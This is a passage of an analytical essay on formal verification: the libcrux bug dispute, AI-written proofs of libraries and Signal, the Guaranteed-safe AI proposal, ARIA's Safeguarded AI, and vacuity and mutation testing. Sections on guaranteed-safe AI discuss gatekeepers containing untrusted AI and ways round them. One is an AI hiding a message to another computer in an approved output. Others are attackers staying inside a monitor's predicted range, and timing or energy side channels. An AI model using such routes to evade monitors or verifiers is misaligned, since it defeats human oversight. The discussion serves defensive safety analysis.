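Kobeissi uses the thirteen bugs to derive five types of boundary failure and a lightweight audit for detecting them. Simple checks would have caught some of the errors above without redoing a proof. Comparing the status page with the build settings would have revealed the skipped proofs, and trying the decompression formula on zero would have revealed the wrong constant.

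He also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same five types of boundary failure there. The two projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how systematically they documented what was proved, whether they ran the proofs automatically whenever the code changed, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. These three practices take much less work than extending the proofs. Two projects are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that boundary failures come with verifying large libraries and aren't peculiar to Cryspen.

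### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first findings a week after Kobeissi published them. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he says that not all of libcrux is verified and that the repository documents which modules and properties are proved for each package. The library was still in pre-release, and users had to trust the Rust compiler, the tools that connect Rust to F*, and any system libraries. Cryspen offered no proof against side channels in the compiled program, and he asks anyone whose threat model includes them to contact the company before using libcrux.

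Bhargavan also gives evidence from HACL*, an older library he helped build, which Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C that support the generated code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, typically on kinds of computer the project hadn't tested. That matches what Fonseca and colleagues saw in distributed systems, and Bhargavan likewise concludes that a proof narrows the search for bugs.

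His most disputed sentence is "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". When he wrote it on 12 February, the published findings were all in unverified code. Symbolic Software then announced the three errors in specifications and proofs. None of them made the released code wrong, so his sentence is still true if "code" means the program that users run. His statement that all the code must be reverified with every change to the repository is harder to defend, because Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on the slow proofs.

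A careful reader of the repository could learn that some modules had no proof, but the status page was wrong about others. Someone who read only the marketing would have learned neither fact. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week.

Kobeissi's claims grew during the dispute. On 7 March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) put the total at eleven vulnerabilities. The paper has gone through sixteen revisions since February, and a note on the major rewrite gives the total as thirteen, eleven of them new discoveries. That rewrite also added the comparison with Amazon, so someone citing an early version may be citing a paper that covers only unverified code.

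He was also in open dispute with Cryspen. He says Cryspen blocked his company's account, closed his company's proposed fixes as not made in good faith, and merged the same fixes four days later. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*, which summarises reporting by The Register, quotes a critic who thought his handling of the matter was neither proportionate nor in good faith. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* takes his side and quotes Bhargavan's admission to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". His company, Symbolic Software, sells audits and in May released a competitor to hpke-rs. The evidence for the bugs doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the code is public and Cryspen adopted the fixes, but his judgements about Cryspen's honesty deserve more caution.

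### A translator that nobody has verified

F* does not accept Rust code, so Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust into F*, and the proofs are about the translation. If the translation differs from the program that runs, a sound proof may not apply to that program. The same problem arises when someone certifies a neural network over the real numbers but runs it in floating-point arithmetic.

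In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi examined hax's 35 translation steps and the F* definitions they rely on. He wrote five small cryptographic programs that each broke an assumption about the translation. All five compiled, passed ordinary tests and went through hax without warnings, but each had a security property that the proof could not guarantee.

| Assumption | Cryptography in the example | Passed F*'s full check |
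|---|---|---|
| The proof can reason about what every loop does | ML-DSA signing | No |
| The same assumption | ML-KEM random sampling | No |
| The program stops if a calculation overflows | ML-KEM arithmetic | Yes |
| Facts that the developer asserts without proof are true | Ed25519 signatures | Yes |
| The proof library defines what each basic operation does | ChaCha20 encryption | Yes |

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* attributes the two failed checks to an unrelated limitation of F* and says that projects using hax usually accept such modules without full checking. These two examples are weaker evidence than the others, because full verification would at least have alerted the developer.

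The examples differ in how far they count against hax. Overflow matters only if the program is compiled to let numbers wrap around silently, as released Rust software usually is, and some other part of the program lets them grow too large. In the ChaCha20 example, the code is correct and the translation is faithful, but F* has no definition of the cipher's bit rotations, so it would also accept code that rotated by the wrong amounts. The Ed25519 example requires a developer to assert something false. F* can derive anything from a false assertion, so every later property in that function becomes provable. An honest developer could make this mistake, but the example matters most when a dishonest one wants insecure code to pass as verified.

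Kobeissi wrote these programs to test hax, so they don't by themselves show flaws in released software. He also confirmed that hax gives real guarantees for simpler code, such as loops with fixed limits and arithmetic with stated bounds. He told the maintainers before publishing, and says that one line would fix the default setting behind the loop problem. Bhargavan had already said in February that users must trust hax. Kobeissi's paper adds a list of particular ways that trust could fail.

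### A no-crash property, read closely

One way to avoid trusting either a translator or the compiler is to verify the compiled program, the instructions that the processor executes. Such proofs are extremely long, but AI can write them. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

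The project began with existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a function that passes generated data to some part of the library. The team restated the expected outcome of the test as a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and gives the property, which amounts to:

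> When the test program runs in the model on any input smaller than 64 MB, it exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The model describes a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. In the general form of a security claim, the attacker class A contains everyone who can choose the contents of the input but do nothing else. This is a realistic attacker for a library that opens files from strangers, where memory errors are a serious danger because some let an attacker run their own code.

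| What the attacker does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Sends a malformed file under 64 MB to make the tested code write outside its memory | Yes |
| Sends one that triggers a failed assertion | Yes |
| Sends a file of 64 MB or more | No |
| Reaches a function that the fuzz test never calls | No |
| Exploits two threads changing the same data at once | No |
| Makes the library return a wrong answer without crashing | No |
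| Learns a secret from how long the library takes | No |
| Attacks a copy compiled for an x86 or Arm processor | No |
| Attacks a copy without the fixes that the proof required | No |

Hardly any servers or personal computers use RISC-V, so the copies compiled for other processors matter most in practice. The proved absence of errors in the RISC-V version is still evidence about the source code, but a different compiler setting or processor could introduce an error that this version lacks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a whole x86 program running under Linux. The method is therefore not limited to RISC-V in principle, although x86 is harder to model.

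Claude found hundreds of bugs during the project, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. When the team had to fix code before verifying it, the guarantee applies only to the fixed version, and users don't benefit until that version reaches their computers.

A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out wrong answers, and no choice of processor or software update can close that gap. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bug for behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules of how a program should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. With the missing check in hpke-rs, for example, the program runs normally but agrees on a predictable key. The processor-dependent bug in libcrux also produced wrong results rather than a crash. Of the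 six vulnerabilities that Symbolic Software listed in February, a no-crash proof would clearly have caught only one, in which a single malformed message stopped the program.

In the introduction to its post, Anthropic writes of needing to prove that code is "free of bugs", which is a much stronger claim than this property. But the post has a section on limitations, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits it with stating both the limits and the trusted base. The post warns against taking "verified" to mean "safe against hostile files". Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved. He argues that this matters more now because readers once relied on years of peer review and use to expose trivial theorems, and AI produces proofs far too fast for that.

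### Beyond crashes

Proving that a library gives right answers requires a specification of what those answers are, and some libraries already have one. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

Security properties of a messaging protocol are harder to specify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove several such properties of compiled code from libsignal, the software behind Signal's encryption. One is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

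Unlike the no-crash proofs, this guarantee covers an attacker who wants to read messages and never causes an error. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the Signal proofs concern a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation as outside the proof. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker who can guess a user's keys because a phone generated them badly.

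The researchers also tried their method on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that AlphaProof Code identified the flaws and that those versions could not be verified. This is evidence about the specification as well as the code, because the flawed versions would have passed if the specification had been too weak.

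## Guaranteed-safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to describe things like the human immune system, and the people who will act on an AI's advice, in enough mathematical detail for the AI's outputs to carry a proof that they are unlikely to cause harm. A proof about compiled code can rely on a description of what each processor instruction does because engineers designed the processor and wrote its manual, but no such manual exists for the immune system or for people.

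Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but the comparison leaves out people who deliberately look for weaknesses in AI systems.

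### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the predicted outcomes are acceptable under the specification, and the output is used only if they are.

Suppose an AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for a power grid. The world model describes how power stations, cables and demand would respond, and the specification requires the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million. The verifier approves the schedule only if it can establish that bound. This check doesn't depend on how the AI found the schedule, so the AI can be a large neural network that nobody understands.

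In the paper's formal definition, a world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the right probabilities. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. If the specification limits the chance of harm over n steps, the certificate amounts to:

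> Under every distribution that m allows, the chance that π leads to harm within n steps is at most δ.

This bounds harm only in the model, and only the kinds of harm that the specification names. To connect the model to the real world, the definition also requires the model to cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification. The verifier can't check this requirement, because it has only the model. In the general form of a security claim, the requirement is one of the conditions E.

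Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one isn't equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
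| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
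| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a good verifier can't make up for a poor world model. Level 9 verification with a level 1 world model gives a sound bound on what happens inside a simulator that may be wrong.

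### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both worked on the 2024 paper, had made a bolder case the year before in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They wanted safety even against a superintelligent adversary. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he meant that physics would rule out the harm, not merely that the evidence would persuade a judge.

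Their plan requires proofs about machines as well as software. Each program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would run only programs that had one. Secure hardware would enforce similar rules, called provable contracts, on drones, DNA synthesisers and the factories that make AI chips. They apply the plan to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

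Dalrymple and colleagues claim less than Tegmark and Omohundro, accepting bounds on probability where Tegmark and Omohundro speak of impossibility. They also recommend continuing with tests and other methods, and say that guaranteed-safe AI may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. They cite the 2023 paper as one example of their approach, but an objection to its claims doesn't automatically apply to theirs.

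Tegmark and Omohundro base their "only path" argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may find that way. Their conclusion is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the description is incomplete, the violation may occur only in a situation that the axioms allow but the real world doesn't. More importantly for security, a proof excludes only the violations that the axioms can describe, so it doesn't rule out an attack that uses something missing from them.

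Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of this limit. They write that their approach needs formal models of the hardware and of the adversary's capabilities, and they list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also accept that an attacker with enough energy could probably destroy any device. Neither the paper's title nor its claim that breaking a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible" includes these qualifications.

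### Where the adversary is

A power grid operator might worry about people who interfere with the grid, people who tamper with the safety system, and the AI that writes the schedule. A world model has to treat each of them differently.

People can change what happens after the AI acts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would undermine conclusions from earlier road tests. They suggest a world model that lists everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will do, and a verifier that checks the specification against every item. Such a proof covers a saboteur as well as a careless driver, provided the list includes what the saboteur does.

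Tampering changes the system that the proof describes. An attacker might replace a sensor or alter the program that checks certificates. The 2024 paper cites row-hammer attacks on memory chips as a reason to extend proofs down to the hardware. A world model of the grid alone would omit these attacks, because the safety system isn't part of the grid.

The AI may find an output that meets the specification in the model but causes harm the model can't express. For example, if a model of a power grid can't represent messages, a schedule could satisfy every limit on blackouts and also contain a hidden message to another computer. An AI that minimises cost will choose the harmful schedule if it is slightly cheaper, even if the AI isn't malicious.

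Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a specification using a simple proxy for "harm" may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable. The same applies to the world model, because an optimiser can exploit its errors too.

### A DNA synthesiser that requires a proof

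Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. In the 2024 version, an AI approves a genetic sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Under the specification, the AI rejects sequences that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accepts beneficial ones. The paper describes the world model only as the relationship between molecular structures and pathology, but a proof of the whole specification would need a model of much more than that.

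| What the world model must describe | Adversary it concerns |
|---|---|
| How any product, including a new one, affects the human body | AI that designs a harmful sequence |
| How those effects differ between people and change over time | AI that designs a harmful sequence |
| What customers might do with the product | People who misuse an approved order |
| What other materials and equipment customers might have | People who misuse an approved order |
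| Whether the machine makes exactly what the verifier approved | People who tamper with the machine |
| How someone could alter the machine, its software or its records | People who tamper with the machine |

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even the top row is out of reach. He says that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 simulated minutes of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

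Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a proof can rule out infection without predicting an illness. It would model every pairing of a protein encoded by the virus's genes with a protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus could not infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is a safe mistake.

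Ammann's version needs a far smaller model than Dickson's, but it also proves less. The 2024 specification includes toxic chemicals, and a toxin can harm someone without any virus entering a cell, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who wants a toxin, however accurate the model of cell entry is. Ammann says the full scheme is too hard for current technology. She would combine it with a stock of antibodies and monitoring for outbreaks, which would still help if the model were wrong.

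Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only what is on the list. He said that he and Tegmark had not proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. Using a list is much more practical, because the proof doesn't have to cover any biology. It is also narrower than the proposal in the 2023 paper, which describes design software that produces only what is "provably safe for humans". With a list, the proof covers an AI that requests an unlisted sequence, and covers tampering to the extent that the hardware model does. It does not cover a mistake by the board or the misuse of an approved product.

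The 2024 paper also suggests a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's post cited this passage and objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal. The objection is fair, because a list of forbidden pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. But the list wouldn't cover an unlisted pathogen designed by an AI, and the ability to design such pathogens is what makes advanced AI a new kind of threat to biosecurity.

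### How much a model error costs

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most δ if the world model is right, and there is a chance ε that the model omits something decisive. In the worst case, an omission always leads to harm. The overall bound is then:

> P(harm) ≤ (1 − ε) × δ + ε

With δ at one in a million and ε at 1%, this is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1.0001%. Almost all of that comes from ε, so a proof that made δ a thousand times smaller would still leave an overall bound of about 1%.

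| Chance of a decisive omission | Overall bound if the proof gives 1 in 1,000 | Overall bound if the proof gives 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

Stronger proofs are therefore worth the effort only once the world model is extremely reliable. If the model has a 1% chance of omitting something relevant, engineers would gain far more from checking the model than from tightening the proof.

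Dalrymple and colleagues disclose a version of this arithmetic in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world over n steps with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)^n

For an error chance of 0.01% per step, this is 99.9% after 10 steps, 90.5% after 1,000 and 37% after 10,000. The footnote doesn't explain how to find ε.

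In ordinary engineering, the natural source for ε is the model's record. If its predictions failed on one day in a hundred, 1% is a reasonable estimate for tomorrow. But that record measures how often normal use runs into an omission in the model, and an adversary searches for omissions, so the same model's error rate depends on who is using it. Suppose that one in a million of the outputs the verifier would approve exploits an omission. An AI that picks an approved output at random has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. An AI that examines five million random approved outputs, and can recognise a harmful one, has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

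One could instead define ε as the chance that the model contains any decisive omission. The bound then holds against every adversary, because it already assumes that the adversary finds the omission. But the model's past accuracy is poor evidence for ε, since a model can predict well for years despite an omission that nobody has exploited. For instance, seL4's processor model left out the exclusive monitor, and no ordinary use of the kernel would have made that obvious. An ε of 1% would be an expert's opinion, which may be useful, but the certificate would appear much more precise than that opinion.

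Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general reasons for optimism. They argue that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be dangerous, so if such AI is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This overlooks that an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to harm, while the defender's model has to cover all of them. Their second reason is more convincing. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An outsider can read a list like the one for DNA synthesis and point out what is missing, which is much harder with a neural network trained to behave well.

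### The replies to the critics

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

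Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design still requires somebody to show that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model of the world, but answers that the model can be useful without being exact and that engineers can add protections for when it is wrong. Most of her replies work well for accidents, but less consistently for an attacker who knows about the protections and adapts.

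Her most important reply is sound overapproximation, which means building a model that allows for more than can happen. Such a model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise. This approach also answers Dickson's complaint that nobody can measure a system's starting conditions in full. It is a strong defence against an adaptive attacker who manipulates quantities in the model, because the proof already covers the worst temperature the attacker could choose. It does not protect against attacks on quantities that the model leaves out. For example, if the model includes the temperature but not the thermometer's readings, an attacker could corrupt those readings.

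Hatfield-Dodds, replying in the comments, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. He worries that modellers, to ensure soundness, will allow for so many possible outcomes that the verifier can approve almost nothing. That is a serious problem for a model of human behaviour, but his objection is too strong for simpler systems. Ammann's cell-entry test would be far from vacuous if biologists could make it sound, and engineers routinely use safe upper limits on temperatures and loads.

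A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the two disagree. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. No proof bounds the error of that approximation, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted. An adaptive attacker can try to cause harm while keeping every measurement within the predicted range. Overapproximation makes this easier, because the more behavior a model allows for, the fewer observations contradict it. An attacker may also trigger false alarms to force the system onto its backup controller. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a similar risk with devices that disable themselves when they detect tampering.

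Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but says that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is wrong because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and a monitor partly checks whether it is. But the need for a monitor does show that "guaranteed" overstates what the proof provides.

Short horizons leave less time for the model to go wrong, as the formula for n steps shows. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that a cautious backup controller could still bring the system to safety, rather than prove that a powerful controller is safe forever. If the next steps might make recovery impossible, the backup takes over. This suits a power grid or an aircraft, where danger usually shows in the system's current state. An adaptive attacker would look for actions whose harm appears later,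 or for a state that the model wrongly treats as recoverable. The design doesn't suit DNA synthesis, because no backup controller can recall a sample that a customer has already received.

Ammann has a separate answer to hidden messages. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This works even against a very clever AI, because it limits what the AI can communicate whether or not anyone can recognise a message. However, most real tasks have many acceptable solutions. For these, Ammann suggests that the verifier could limit the amount of information in the AI's choice, though this is less rigorous.

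One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that manipulating a person takes at least some minimum number of bits, and limiting the AI to fewer than that. The second commenter acknowledged that nobody knows the right number, and that an AI might also send information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The proof would therefore depend on an unmeasured fact about people, and the system would still need protection against side channels.

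Dickson also asks how buyers can know that a proof describes their machine. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and he expects buyers would need continuous physical inspections. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that links each certificate to a particular system. The cryptography stops a supplier from secretly swapping in a different program, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor built into the chip. Ammann accepts that the buyer must be able to trust the hardware.

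Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications until it was too late. AI has since written the very long proofs about software libraries discussed earlier, so proof writing is no longer the main obstacle. But people had already described the processors those libraries ran on. There is much less evidence that AI can build a trustworthy model of a disease or a society, which was the harder part of Dickson's objection.

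Ammann limits the proposal's scope more clearly than the 2024 paper does. She thinks it suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. It is meant for AI that may be too dangerous to interact with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by itself. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, the assumption about what the AI can't yet do is an attack-model expectation, since no operator can stop an AI from being cleverer than the designers expected. Tegmark and Omohundro's superintelligent adversary is outside the proposal's scope.

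Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship, objects that advocates switch between two descriptions of the approach. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether it is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. He adds that different advocates often make the two arguments, so no single person need be inconsistent. Omohundro answers that any complex system without a proof is likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will probably find every vulnerability. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it is an equally good reason to expect powerful AI to find whatever a world model leaves out.

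### How Safeguarded AI changed its target

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

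By late November 2025, ARIA had cancelled a planned £18 million grant to develop the machine-learning side of the system. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon appear without it. The programme instead broadened its work on mathematical tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

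ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for applications in the physical world. According to the programme page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper stops only the AI that people connect to it, so an attacker who can download a dangerous model can run it without one. The original plan included the environmental assumption that everyone would use gatekeepers, but only governments and companies acting together could have enforced this.

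Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new direction in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools, which should eventually help people model energy systems, medical devices and other physical systems. The initial applications are in cybersecurity. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

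ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals from the same month, limits the new adversary to "pure cyber" attacks, which reach software by sending data over a network or another connection. A footnote excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of the cost.

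The call's introduction claims that if designers can specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that it keeps to them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". The call later warns that the specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks and that the trusted base may fail in use. ARIA therefore plans to hire an independent team to attack each system. In each eight-week cycle, the developers spend six weeks building and verifying, the attackers spend one week trying to break the result, and the last week is for reviewing the findings and the next target.

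The new target makes the world model much easier to write, since it has to describe programs and processors but not diseases and crowds. It also changes the adversary. The gatekeeper was meant to contain an untrusted AI whose own outputs might be harmful, while the verified software is meant to withstand outside attacks by people and AI systems. A verified firewall could protect a water company from an AI that tries to break into its network, but it would not stop the company's own AI from recommending a dangerous dose of chlorine.

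## Testing whether a specification and its proof say anything

The attackers whom ARIA plans to hire will look for flaws in finished software. Much earlier, a reviewer can check for proofs that are correct but guarantee nothing. Moon and Varshney found such a proof in their document-reading agent, where a verified rule applied to a list that was always empty. Programs can detect many such cases by slightly changing the claim or the system and checking whether the verification result changes as it should.

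### Properties that hold because nothing happens

Specifications of servers and chips often include a property such as "every request is followed by a reply". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, engineers write it as

> G (request → F reply)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". An "if… then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A server that never receives a request therefore satisfies the property, even if its code for sending replies doesn't work.

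Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed an automatic test for this in the 1990s, called vacuity detection. The test replaces one part of the property and runs the verifier again. Replacing "reply" with "false" gives a stricter property, which only a system without any requests can satisfy. If the stricter property also holds, the original result was vacuous, because replies made no difference to it. Replacing "request" with "true" gives the property that replies keep coming forever. If that holds, requests made no difference.

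| System | Original property | "reply" replaced by "false" | "request" replaced by "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no requests and sends no replies | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Gets a few requests and answers each one | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Gets requests, but sends a reply every second regardless | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Only the second system behaves as the property's author probably intended. A verifier can also produce a witness, an example run in which a request occurs and gets a reply. If no witness exists, the property is vacuous.

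The same test can reveal some missing attackers. Suppose a specification requires a server to reject every forged message, but the model includes only honest senders. The property then holds vacuously, and the test detects the vacuity because the property refers to forged messages.

In January 2022, Notional Finance found a vulnerability that allowed double spending in one of its smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. The contract had been formally verified. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues report in *IronSpec* (2024) that part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof could pass with faulty code, and that manual inspection had missed the problem.

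### Damaging the system on purpose

A property can also rule out some behaviour but not enough. Goldweber's team gives the example of sorting numbers. A beginner might require only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. This property isn't vacuous for a program that really sorts, but a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

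Mutation testing can find such gaps. Software testers have long used it to evaluate their tests by inserting a fault into a program and checking whether any test fails. With a verified system, the reviewer inserts a fault into the code and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require the behavior the fault broke.

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server has to recognise duplicates. Otherwise, a single request to add one to a counter might add two. IronFleet, one of three verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied in 2017, handled duplicates correctly. When the researchers changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the code still passed verification.

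IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification didn't cover duplicate requests. They said they had known this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left duplicates to the application. They added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. Their definition may be reasonable, but a user who expected the proof to cover duplicates would have been wrong.

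The team also built a tool that disables random pieces of code in functions the developer selects. It needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover this gap in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. Many attempts fail because IronFleet describes its behaviour in two layers, and the proof breaks unless both layers change in matching ways. A few failed proofs after disabling code at random are therefore weak evidence that a specification is complete.

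### What IronSpec found

IronSpec applies mutation testing to the specification instead of the code. It makes one small change at a time, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". It discards versions that are no stricter than the original, since the proof would pass with those anyway, and vacuous ones. Then it reruns the full proof for each remaining version. If the code also satisfies a stricter specification, the original permits something that the code never does, and a person has to decide whether that was intended.

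Changing the specification has two practical advantages over changing the code. Specifications are shorter, so there are fewer possible changes to try, and a verifier can often determine which of two specifications is stricter.

IronSpec also includes a sanity checker, which looks for outputs the specification doesn't restrict and inputs it never mentions. The checker takes little computing because it doesn't run the verifier. The third technique is to write small proofs about particular examples. For the input [42, 1, 500], a sorting specification should reject the output [42, 500], but the beginner's version accepts it.

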